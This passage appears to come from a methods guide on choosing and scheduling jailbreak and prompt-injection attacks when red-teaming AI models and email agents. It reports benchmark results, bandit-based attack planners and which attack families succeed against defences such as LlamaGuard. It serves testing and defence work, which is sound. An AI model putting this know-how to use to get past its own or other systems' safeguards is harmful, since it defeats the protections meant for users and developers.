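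### Greedy coverage with risk weights

For greedy selection, the team needs a table of which attacks expose which weaknesses, a weight for each weakness, and the number of attacks it can run, k. The risk scores from the ranking stage can serve as weights. The value of a set of attacks is the total weight of the weaknesses that at least one attack in the set exposes. The team starts with an empty set, adds the attack that raises this value most, and repeats until the set has k attacks.

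Weights matter most when the budget is tight. With two tests and equal weights, A and D together expose seven weaknesses, and so do B and D. If weakness 5 could lead to a company-wide theft, the team might give it a weight of 10 and every other weakness a weight of 1. B is then worth 13 and A is worth 4, so the team would choose B and D.

Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set. Suppose three attacks expose weaknesses {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, and the team can run two. Greedy selection picks the third attack first and ends with five weaknesses, although the other two attacks together expose all six. But a greedy set of k attacks always has at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best possible value, a fraction that never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

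This guarantee has three conditions:

- Adding an attack never lowers the value of a set.
- An attack never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set contained within it. Mathematicians call this diminishing-returns property submodularity.
- Every attack costs the same, so that the only limit is the number of attacks.

Counting exposed weaknesses meets the first two conditions, unless some attacks work only together. For example, one email might plant a note in the assistant's memory and another might trigger it. Neither email exposes a weakness alone, so greedy selection might skip both. The team can avoid this by listing the two emails as a single attack.

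Choosing is harder when attacks take different amounts of time. If a team has ten days and picks attacks by value per day, it will choose a one-day attack worth 2 over a ten-day attack worth 10, and then have too little time left for the more valuable one. A simple precaution is to compare the greedy set with the best single attack that fits in the time available.

The guarantee also assumes that the table is correct, which is a bigger problem in practice because the table comes from earlier agents and a new agent may have different weaknesses. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compared families of jailbreak programs on several models. Against GPT-4, programs that revised each attempt in response to the model's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time, while those that generated independent variants succeeded 45.0% of the time. Against GPT-5.1, the first family succeeded 26.8% of the time and the second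 50.9%. A subset chosen from the GPT-4 results would therefore have favoured the family that was less effective against GPT-5.1.

### How much a ranking loses

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares ranking attacks with searching directly for a good set. Its method, A-MESS, selects attacks for building a defence, not for measuring how well one works. A developer uses the chosen attacks as training data or as examples in the model's prompt, and a set is valued by how safe the defended model becomes. An attack can be useful for this even if it never works. Role-play jailbreaks never succeeded against an undefended Llama-3-8B, yet they ranked second of the ten kinds of attack for building a defence.

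The selection problem has the same form for both purposes. Zhou, Lu and colleagues rank attacks by Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average amount an attack adds to a set, taken over every order in which the attacks could join. In the invented example, credit for each weakness is split equally among the attacks that expose it, so D gets 3, while A, B and C get 5/3 each. Ranking by Shapley value would therefore select D and any two of the others, which together expose all eight weaknesses.

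This ranking can still favor duplicate attacks if they expose many weaknesses. If two identical attacks expose the same ten weaknesses, each gets credit for five. Both then rank above an attack that alone exposes four other weaknesses. A team that runs the top two attacks would find ten weaknesses, while greedy selection of two attacks would find 14.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues measured the difference on 90 artificial problems. Each problem had 20 imaginary attacks and a formula that gave a value to each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets. The formulas made some attacks redundant and others complementary. On their scale, 0% is the average value of a random set and 100% is the value of the best set of the same size.

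| Method | 3 attacks | 5 attacks | 7 attacks | 9 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by value alone | 53.1% | 46.7% | 37.8% | 31.5% |
| Ranking by exact Shapley value | 61.1% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 69.3% |
| Greedy subset search | 85.5% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 82.7% |

Ranking attacks by individual contribution, including a version that estimated the Shapley values, reached roughly 60 to 71% of the possible gain, while greedy search reached at least 82.69%. Ranking attacks by their value alone got worse as the set grew, presumably because it kept adding duplicates. Greedy search evaluates 144 sets to choose nine attacks, while an exhaustive search evaluates 167,960.

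These percentages depend on the patterns that Zhou, Lu and colleagues built into the problems. They also ran a smaller test on a real model, Ministral-3-8B, with ten kinds of attack. The best pair found by greedy search gave a defence score of 0.85 out of 1, while the two attacks with the highest success rates gave 0.57. For sets of four, the scores were closer, at 0.94 and 0.86. This test did not include ranking by Shapley value, so the comparison with that method relies on the artificial problems.

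The same test shows that the 63% guarantee may not apply when the attacks are used to build a defence. The guarantee requires that adding attacks never lowers the score, but adding two attacks to one pair lowered it from 0.64 to 0.56. This is less of a concern for measurement, because an extra test can't undo the discovery of a weakness.

### Facility location

A team that doesn't know which weaknesses each attack exposes can choose by similarity instead. Facility location is a method named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Here the library's attacks are the customers, and the selected attacks are the warehouses. The team needs the library, a similarity score for every pair of attacks and the number of attacks to select. It looks for the set S that maximises

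f(S) = Σᵢ∈V maxⱼ∈S s(i, j)

where V is the whole library and s(i, j) is the similarity between attacks i and j. For each attack in the library, the formula finds the most similar selected attack and adds that similarity to the total. The team can build the set greedily, and the 63% guarantee applies if no similarity is negative.

Suppose a library contains three fake manager emails and one fake system notice. The manager emails have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the notice, and every attack has a similarity of 1 to itself. Choosing two manager emails gives 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.1. Choosing one manager email and the notice gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.8, so the method selects the more varied pair.

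*ContextualJailbreak* used facility location to choose harmful requests, not attacks. It reduced 278 requests from HarmBench to 50, because running every attack on the full set would have taken days of computing. A language model converted each request into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and the study compared these lists to score how similar the requests were. It set a quota for each of five categories of harm and ran the greedy method separately within each category.

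The selected requests had a coverage score of 0.629, which was 11.1% better than random selection and close to the exact optimum of 0.631. The greedy method took less than a hundredth of a second, so there was little reason to use a more complex one. The minimum coverage was only 0.246, which suggests that at least one request had no close representative in the subset, but this was still the highest minimum among the ten selection methods compared.

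For attacks, the main risk is that similar wording doesn't mean a similar mechanism. Adding a fake system tag to an email may barely change its similarity score, but the tag could defeat a defence that stops the plain email. Large groups can also crowd out unusual attacks. Suppose a library has 100 manager emails and one strange attack with a similarity of 0.2 to the nearest selected email. Selecting the strange attack adds 0.8 to the total, while selecting one more manager email adds 5 if it raises the manager emails' average similarity to their nearest selected email from 0.80 to 0.85. Removing near-duplicates first or setting quotas by class reduces this problem.

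### Pairwise combination testing

Some weaknesses appear only when two properties of an attack occur together. Pairwise testing, a method from software testing, includes every allowed pair of property values at least once. The team lists the properties that can vary, their possible values and any impossible combinations. A program then generates a covering array, a short list of tests that together contain every allowed pair. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several such programs, including ACTS and PICT.

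The email assistant might have four properties with three values each, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Nine tests are enough to include every pair of values from different properties.

| Test | Route | Technique | Goal | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email | Authority claim | Leak prices | At once |
| 2 | Email | Fake system notice | Redirect invoices | Later in the session |
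| 3 | Email | Invented scenario | Delete meetings | In a later session |
| 4 | Attachment | Authority claim | Redirect invoices | In a later session |
| 5 | Attachment | Fake system notice | Delete meetings | At once |
| 6 | Attachment | Invented scenario | Leak prices | Later in the session |
| 7 | Invitation | Authority claim | Delete meetings | Later in the session |
| 8 | Invitation | Fake system notice | Leak prices | In a later session |
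| 9 | Invitation | Invented scenario | Redirect invoices | At once |

*TestifAI* (2026), which applies the idea to deep learning systems, points out that the idea assumes most failures come from interactions between only a few properties. If a weakness appears only when three particular values occur together, the team will probably miss it, because the nine tests in this example include only 36 of the 108 possible triples.

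The result also depends on how the team splits an attack into properties. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, makes this point about its descriptions of altered images and text. In the email example, a team could merge route and technique into one property with nine values. It would then need at least 27 tests to pair each of those values with each of the three goals, and the plan would include every combination of route, technique and goal.

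*M³-Test* also warns against judging a set by input coverage alone, and instead counts the failures that a reduced set exposes. With agents, counting failures requires repeated runs. Running each of the nine tests 20 times takes 180 runs. If the runs are independent, an injection with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of working at least once in its 20 runs.

Experts can also choose combinations by hand. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI builds jailbreaks from small components and compares how many it finds by combining them at random with how many it finds with expert guidance. Random search also gives an average cost of finding a jailbreak that works broadly, which is hard to estimate from a few expert-picked combinations.

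### Breaking models and telling them apart

A set of attacks that finds many weaknesses may be poor at comparing models. If every attack breaks every model, all the models score 100% and the test can't show which is safest. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) examined this trade-off by selecting 500 jailbreak prompts from a large generated pool in different ways.

They began with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and used existing attack programs to turn them into jailbreaks. Four small open models then served as development models, on which they checked how many models each prompt broke. They tried four ways of selecting from the pool:

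- RandomSelection ignores the results and serves as a baseline.
- RankBySuccess takes the prompts that break the most development models.
- BestPerGoal cycles through the harmful requests, taking the most successful remaining prompt for each.
- CombinedSelection takes the best prompt for each request, then fills the remaining places by success.

The main test used ten other models. Effectiveness is the average attack success rate across them. Separability is the share of the 45 pairs of models whose success rates have non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

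| Method | Effectiveness, single-turn | Separability, single-turn | Effectiveness, multi-turn | Separability, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomSelection | 53.1% | 86.7% | 46.0% | 68.9% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 64.0% | 62.2% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 75.6% | 78.1% | 80.0% |

For single-turn prompts, random selection was the best at telling models apart, and the method that broke models most often was the worst. The difference between RankBySuccess and BestPerGoal was six pairs of models. RankBySuccess also left out 22.5% of the harmful requests, while BestPerGoal and CombinedSelection included them all.

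The multi-turn results don't show the same trade-off. CombinedSelection had both the highest effectiveness and the highest separability, and BestPerGoal had the lowest separability. A team therefore can't assume that weaker attacks will give a better comparison.

Which subset to choose depends on how the team will use the results. A team looking for faults in one agent can favour prompts that break most models. If it wants to know whether a new version is safer, it also needs prompts that sometimes fail, because a prompt that breaks both versions every time can't show an improvement. CombinedSelection seems a reasonable compromise, since it lost only 1.5 points of effectiveness in the single-turn test and still included every request.

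### At least one attack per class

Organisations that publish their results also need a selection they can explain. A simple method is to take a taxonomy of attacks, remove the classes that cannot work on the agent, and choose at least one attack from each remaining class. This requires a library that labels each attack by class. The team gives any spare tests to the classes with the highest risk. If A, B and C from the first example belong to one class and D to another, one attack from each class exposes seven of the eight weaknesses.

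This method needs no past results, but it relies on one attack to represent many. If all four attacks in the example belonged to the same class, a team might test only A and miss weaknesses 6, 7 and 8.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark designers need a taxonomy of attacks to justify which ones they include. Without a taxonomy, well-publicised jailbreak styles crowd out others, and an auditor can't tell why some attacks are in the benchmark and others aren't. Their paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, sets out the method for a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests of AI systems.

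The attacks came from a literature search whose search terms and inclusion rules were decided in advance. A separate rule admits attacks that quickly become prominent, for instance through press coverage or security advisories. Each attack prompt is assigned to exactly one leaf of the taxonomy according to its main mechanism.

### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the first full test built on this method. The taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves, and it also has three tiers. Tier 1 contains the mechanisms whose results the benchmark reports, while Tiers 2 and 3 support wider research and future expansion.

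The benchmark uses 12 attacks, covering at least one leaf in each of the taxonomy's eight categories. It isn't described as covering all 17 leaves, and could cover at most 12 if each attack represents one leaf. For each attack, the developers tried various published settings on about 15 practice requests and three models, then kept the settings with the highest success rates.

MLCommons implemented attacks from all eight categories but has scores for only seven. The eighth, "content framing and deception", has no results because the automated judge couldn't properly assess its attack, which was later dropped from the scoring. A set can lose coverage like this after selection, so a team might include a spare attack in each category, preferably one that produces a different kind of response.

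MLCommons selected the harmful requests separately. It ran about 12,000 practice prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. It then ranked these by how many systems had responded safely, and human reviewers chose 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. This favours requests that most systems refuse, so a jailbreak can change the response. But the 264 requests are not a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate how often systems respond unsafely to harmful requests in general.

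MLCommons gave each request to eight open-weight models, both on its own and inside the jailbreaks. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they detected the jailbreaks or failed to interpret them.

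The choice of attacks had a large effect on these figures. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, including encoding tricks and direct attempts to override the rules, produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. The same models would have looked much less safe if MLCommons had used a larger share of role-play attacks, and somewhat safer if it had used a larger share of encoding attacks.

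Errors by the automated judge make the absolute rates even less certain. When Maple, Yucel and colleagues compared the judge with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The false-alarm rate must have been lower in the main test, because a rate of 37.9% would have made the measured unsafe rate at least 37.9%, about twice the reported figure. Nobody has measured how much lower it was. Maple, Yucel and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise and grade each model relative to a reference system.

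MLCommons keeps the specific attacks secret to stop developers from training models to resist only those 12, and to avoid helping attackers. Authorised auditors can see the attacks, and one member organisation has already reviewed how they work. Other readers know the categories but can't check whether the attacks within them are representative or whether several expose the same weakness. Secrecy therefore weakens one of the main advantages of selecting by class, that outsiders can check the selection. A company testing its own agent has less need for secrecy, because it can give its testers the full list and still keep it from the people who train the model.

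The benchmark also excludes agents, tools and multi-turn attacks. The earlier methodology paper excludes prompt injections that arrive through outside content. A good grade is therefore almost no evidence that an email assistant would refuse to obey a hostile message. A company could reuse the selection method for its assistant, but it would need a taxonomy that includes delivery routes and memory, and tests that check the assistant's actions as well as its replies.

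### Choosing attacks by source

Some researchers collect attacks from trusted sources instead of balancing them across a taxonomy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, took 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, professional red-teaming organisations and published research. They wanted to know how much a jailbreak reduces a model's ability to answer difficult questions, so they chose attacks that skilled people had developed, many against deployed safeguards.

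Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 use ciphers to disguise the text. So do 11 of the 15 bug bounty attacks in the paper's catalogue, likely because participants were trying to get past classifiers that scan text for dangerous content, and encoding the text is an obvious way to do that. The selection reflects what worked or seemed promising against one kind of defence. By comparison, encoding is one of eight categories in the MLCommons taxonomy.

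The mix of jailbreaks affects the study's main result. Averaged over the jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. Complex ciphers reduced performance more than most other methods because the model has to decode the request before answering. A set with fewer ciphers would probably have shown a smaller average loss, at least for the models more capable than Haiku. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also plot ciphers separately from other jailbreaks, so readers can see the difference.

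Choosing attacks by source is useful for learning what skilled attackers can do, and it can bring in attacks that researchers have not published. It is less suitable for measuring coverage, because people who face the same safeguard and the same rewards often arrive at similar ideas. A team can get some of both benefits by collecting attacks from several sources and then selecting from them by class or by greedy coverage. For the email assistant, the team should also check that the sources include people who attacked agents through email, because a bounty for chatbot jailbreaks may contain no such attacks.

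## Reallocating tests as results arrive and deciding when to stop

A fixed subset makes results comparable, but a team that sticks to it may keep running attacks that have already failed many times. A team that mainly wants to find weaknesses can use each result to choose its next test. It then has to decide when further testing is no longer worth the effort.

### Attack selection as a bandit problem

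Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after an old nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each pull may win money, and it also gives a little more information about that machine. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record may miss a better one that lost its first few pulls, but playing every machine equally wastes money on the bad ones. For a red team, each attack is a machine and each success is a payout. Repeating the attack with the best record is called exploitation, and trying less-tested attacks is called exploration.

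Three rules for balancing the two are common in red-teaming research:

- Epsilon-greedy uses the attack with the best record most of the time and a random attack with a fixed probability ε.
- Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a bonus to each attack's observed success rate and picks the highest total. The bonus is c√(ln n / nᵢ), where n is the total number of tries, nᵢ is the number of tries of that attack and c sets the size of the bonus. Attacks with few tries get a larger bonus.
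- Thompson sampling describes what the team knows about each attack's success rate as a probability distribution. It draws one random value from each distribution and picks the attack with the highest draw. An attack with few tries has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets another chance.

### A worked Thompson sampling update

A team usually has some past results to start from. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, published in October 2026, converts an attack's past success rate p into a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The distribution has two parameters:

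α = κp + ε and β = κ(1 − p) + ε

Here κ, the prior strength, is the number of tries the old success rate counts as. The smoothing constant ε (unrelated to the ε in epsilon-greedy) keeps a past rate of 0% or 100% from being treated as certain. Each new success adds 1 to α, and each new failure adds 1 to β. The mean of the distribution is α / (α + β).

The study used a prior strength of 5 and a smoothing constant of 1. Suppose one attack has worked 60% of the time and another 20%.

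| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Past success rate | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Starting distribution | Beta(4, 3), mean 0.57 | Beta(2, 5), mean 0.29 |
| New results | Four failures | Two successes |
| Updated distribution | Beta(4, 7), mean 0.36 | Beta(4, 5), mean 0.44 |

Six new results reverse the order of the means. But Thompson sampling compares random draws, so its choices change more gradually. At the start, the second attack's draw is higher about 12% of the time. After the update, it is higher about 65% of the time, and the first attack is still tested first in the other 35%. That seems reasonable, since four failures are weak evidence that an attack has stopped working.

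The prior strength controls how quickly new results change the order of the attacks. With a prior strength of 50, the same results would give means of 0.55 and 0.24, and the first attack would stay ahead. A high value is appropriate when the past results come from a nearly identical agent, and a low one when they come from a different model or harness.

### When past rates, judgement and feedback help

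The study tested 30 jailbreaks from the *Jailbreak Foundry* library on three models. For each harmful request, it ran up to five attacks and stopped at the first success. The past success rates came from 50 other requests. It compared four policies for deciding which attacks to run first:

- Past rates: run the attacks in a fixed order, from the highest past success rate to the lowest.
- Model ranking: GPT-4o, an older language model, ranks the attacks for each request. It sees the past rates and short descriptions of the attacks and the target.
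- Thompson sampling: start from the past rates and update them after each request.
- Ranking with feedback: GPT-4o ranks the attacks, and results from earlier requests adjust the ranking.

The study also tested GPT-5.2 with three defences. Backtranslation tries to reconstruct the intent behind a prompt, SmoothLLM checks whether the model responds consistently to altered copies of it, and LlamaGuard is a separate model that detects harmful text. Each cell below shows the percentage of requests for which the first attack worked, followed by the percentage for which at least one of the five worked.

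| Target | Past rates | Model ranking | Thompson sampling | Ranking with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
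| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

Trying attacks in order of their past success rates worked well when the target had no added defence. On DeepSeek and Gemma, no other policy broke more requests in five attempts. Thompson sampling did worse on the first attempt because its random draws changed an order that was already good.

Adding LlamaGuard made the past rates much less useful. The attack with the best past rate fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the most effective. The fixed order succeeded on only 19% of requests in five attempts, compared with 34.6% for the policy that used all three kinds of information. A team will therefore probably need live feedback when it tests an agent with a new defence, even if the model is the same.

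Feedback also helps a team that has no past success rates. On undefended GPT-5.2, a random order broke 19% of requests in five attempts, GPT-4o's ranking broke 55%, and Thompson sampling, which uses feedback, broke 64%. Adding feedback to GPT-4o's ranking broke 61%, slightly fewer than Thompson sampling alone.

One reason may be that this policy gives feedback little weight. The attack that GPT-4o ranks first gets 30 points, the second gets 29, and so on. The policy then adds ln((1 + successes) / (1 + failures)) to each score. Twenty failures and no successes subtract about 3 points, so the attack drops roughly three places. An attack that GPT-4o always ranks twentieth would never get into the top five, so feedback could never show that it works. Giving feedback little weight also makes the policy more stable. Changing the order of the requests changed its five-attempt success rate by at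 most 2 percentage points, compared with 2 to 8 for Thompson sampling. Differences of a percentage point or two between the policies in the table are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

GPT-4o's ranking also used more tokens than it saved on undefended GPT-5.2. Ranking with feedback reduced the tokens used on attacks from 3,535 to 2,446 per request, but the ranking itself used 11,885. About 90% of the ranking's input came from a cache, which makes it cheaper, but Thompson sampling achieved the same reduction without using any tokens for ranking. The ranking would be easier to justify when testing an agent, because each attempt may take many steps and use far more tokens than a single chat response.

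The study tested jailbreaks of chat models, so its percentages don't apply to injections against agents. It also updated its policies only between requests. A team with a larger budget for each scenario could update after every attempt, for example by switching to a different class of attack as soon as two similar ones fail. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* contrasts its fixed library of attacks with systems such as AutoRedTeamer, which use memory or feedback to choose strategies and may also create or combine attacks.

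### Planners that abandon working attacks

A bandit rule can stop testing an attack too early. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) built a planner, described in *RedTWIZ*, for a competition in which teams attacked AI coding assistants. Its bandit arms were seven multi-turn jailbreak strategies. In practice tests, each planner started with 200 conversations divided evenly among the strategies and then chose strategies for another 200.

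The target models are now old, but the results are still informative. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using every strategy equally succeeded 29% of the time, while the three bandit rules succeeded between 57% and 70.5% of the time. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the bandit rules reached 84% or 85%. Horal and colleagues report 78% for equal use, although their counts for the individual strategies give a rate of 82%. The gain was smaller on Llama because nearly all the strategies worked, and bandit rules help most when a few strategies work much better than the rest.

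The rules still favoured some strategies heavily on Llama. Epsilon-greedy used the code completion strategy in 147 of the 200 conversations. Thompson sampling used it in 121 and never used two of the others. Yet when the team used every strategy equally, code completion succeeded in 24 of 28 conversations and one of the strategies Thompson sampling never used succeeded in 25 of 28, which is too close to tell which is better. UCB used code completion 57 times and every other strategy at least four times, with about the same overall success rate. Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition partly because it kept testing a wider range of strategies.

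UCB can also explore too much. When the planner also had to choose among ten categories of malicious request, UCB used the categories almost equally and succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 84% for equal use and 87.5% for epsilon-greedy. With ten options and few conversations for each, the exploration bonuses stayed so large that the success rates had little effect on which category UCB chose.

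Errors in judging success can misdirect any of these rules. In the competition's second tournament, the planner used a strategy with a 25.2% success rate 111 times against the first target, but used one with a 43.5% success rate only 69 times. This is possibly because the planner learned from the team's automated judges, while the final rates follow the organisers' annotation guidelines. Horal and colleagues had chosen a judge of malicious code because it raised few false alarms, but it missed a quarter of the malicious responses in their tests.

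How often a planner uses an attack is therefore a poor measure of the target's weaknesses. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) suggest using these frequencies as a diagnosis in *Red-Bandit*. They trained ten attackers, each specialising in one style, such as slang or role play, and let a bandit rule choose among them. Against GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used slang most often (45.8% of attempts), while UCB used historical scenarios most often (23.7%) and slang in only 7.3% of attempts. The most-used style differed between the two rules for three of the four models examined. A team should treat styles the planner rarely used as untested.

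### Breaking a scenario and finding every weakness

All of these planners count any success as a reward, and *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* also stops at the first success. This suits a team that wants to know whether five attempts are enough to break a system, but it is a poor way to list the system's weaknesses. A fixed order with a limit of five attempts never runs the other 25 attacks in the library. On DeepSeek, the fixed order needed an average of only 1.14 attempts per request, so even the second attack got very little testing.

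Stopping early can also make the remaining attacks look less effective than they are. Suppose a team tests the email assistant in 100 scenarios. Attack A would work in 60 of them, B in 20 and C in 10, and these successes are independent. The team runs A first, then B, then C, and stops at the first success in each scenario.

| Attack | Scenarios where it would work | Scenarios where the team runs it | Successes recorded |
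|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 32 | about 3 |

B and C would still break 28 scenarios after A is fixed, though the developers might conclude that about 11 would remain vulnerable. To find all 28 before the fix, the team has to run B and C in scenarios that A has already broken.

A team that wants to find every weakness should give credit only for new ones. Once an attack has worked often enough to confirm a weakness, another success adds little. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming program that divides its tests between the two aims. The program first reads the agent's tool descriptions and draws a graph of possible routes from outside content to harmful actions. After each test, it updates the evidence for each part of a route and can mark that part as untested, supported, blocked, conditional or saturated. In one example,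 the agent read a hostile calendar entry in all four tests and sent an email in two of them. An approval step blocked another route, and a route through memory was still untested.

The program runs for eight rounds. In each round, a component called Explore proposes up to eight tests of unconfirmed outcomes and little-tested routes. A second, Exploit, proposes up to eight tests that repeat successful attacks, repair partly successful ones or try them through other routes. When a test fails, the program records the step at which it stalled, so later tests can change that step and keep the rest.

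He et al. ran the program with each component alone and with both together. They counted each combination of harmful consequence, injection method and injection location as one unique vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeded.

| Search | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The Exploit-only search had the higher success rate of the two single-component searches but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. A team choosing between them by success rate would have picked the search that found fewer. The size of the gap depends partly on the design, because the Exploit-only search could use only the candidates from the initial reading of the agent. The counts are comparable only to the extent that the searches ran similar numbers of tests. The 96 unique vulnerabilities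 may not be 96 separate defects, since one missing approval step could account for several combinations.

The same conflict appeared when the attacking model changed. On AgentDyn, one of the two test sets, the program succeeded in 42.3% of tests with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 37.8% with the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash. But the stronger model's successes were spread more evenly across kinds of harm, with an evenness score of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for Flash-Lite.

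### How AutoPI trades depth for breadth

AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis built around PIAtlas, has no bandit rule. It guarantees breadth by trying every sub-technique. For each scenario, its full version works in three phases:

1. It tries a fixed attack template, called the seed.
2. It sweeps the taxonomy, using a language model to write one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques.
3. It rewrites each failed injection from the sweep up to three times, keeping the same sub-technique.

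The program makes at most 1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529 attempts and stops at the first success. It first tries the techniques that Damianakis and Psounis considered most promising and leaves most obfuscation techniques until near the end.

The program uses feedback from failed attempts to rewrite an injection. The language model that writes the injections also acts as a judge. In a separate step, it reads the record of the failed attempt and reports why it failed, for example because the agent ignored the text as ordinary data. The report doesn't suggest a fix, so the next rewrite can take a new approach within the same sub-technique. When it writes, the model also sees the document that will contain the injection, with the previous attempt removed, so that it can match the document's style.

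Another version of AutoPI skips the sweep and uses up to 600 attempts to rewrite the seed. The table compares these versions with two rival programs, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. Before the tests, PIMiner had collected a library of attack strategies, and Climbing the Hill had trained its attacking model by reinforcement learning.

| Program | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
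|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, sweep without rewriting | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| AutoPI, sweep and rewriting | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |

The limits give the two competing methods about as much total compute as the full version of AutoPI. Their technique counts come from longer runs of 100 attempts.

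Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full version of AutoPI while using ten fewer techniques, and more than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. Part of AutoPI's lead in breadth comes from counting techniques over a different number of successes for each program. With 98 successes from each, AutoPI's full version used an average of 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. This reduced AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to 2.5.

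Rewriting the seed kept breaking new scenarios long after it stopped finding new techniques. All 20 of its techniques had appeared by the 100th attempt per scenario, and 99% of its successes kept at least one technique from the seed. The sweep had succeeded with 24 techniques by its 100th attempt and 31 by its 529th. Running both broke 70.6% of scenarios with 32 techniques, a gain of only 2.4 percentage points in scenarios but 12 techniques over rewriting the seed alone.

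Rewriting a seed attack helps less when the seed is weak. Damianakis and Psounis reused the AgentDojo seed on IPI Arena, a set of 41 scenarios from another benchmark, and the seed broke none of them. Rewriting the seed and running the full sweep, with 529 attempts each, broke 12 and 14 scenarios respectively. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust target, both methods broke 6 of 97 scenarios, but the sweep succeeded with nine techniques and rewriting with five. These numbers are small, but the sweep broke at least as many scenarios as rewriting on both tests.

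A team can check its seed with few tests by running it once in every scenario. If the seed succeeds in a fair number of them, the team can rewrite it until the gains slow down and then start a sweep. Damianakis and Psounis suggest this combination but have not tested it. A team that wants a full list of working techniques should also keep testing some scenarios after the first success, which AutoPI allows. Otherwise, the sweep tests its last techniques only in the scenarios where all earlier ones failed.

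### Estimating what remains undiscovered

A team can use its results to estimate how much it has yet to find. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on German ciphers in the Second World War, uses the number of things that have appeared exactly once. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, give it as

estimated chance that the next item is new = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of items seen)

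Suppose a team has 200 successful attacks, each using one technique, and six techniques appear only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack will use a technique the team hasn't seen is 6 / 200 = 3%.

To see why this works, imagine removing one of the 200 successes at random. There is a 3% chance that its technique doesn't appear among the other 199. If the successes are independent and come from the same distribution, the next one should have about the same chance of using a new technique.

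The 3% is a share of successes, not of attempts. If the team needed 1,000 attempts to get its 200 successes, the next attempt has about a 6 / 1,000 = 0.6% chance of succeeding with a new technique. At that rate, finding one more technique takes about 167 attempts on average, and the one after that will probably take longer. If each attempt costs $1, the team can decide whether another technique is worth at least $167.

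The estimate is rough for small samples. Rajaraman and colleagues show that its typical error depends on how many kinds have appeared exactly once and how many exactly twice. If four techniques in the example appeared exactly twice, their formula gives a typical error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 1% or 5%. In the worst case, the typical error with 200 items is about 5.6 points, nearly twice the estimate.

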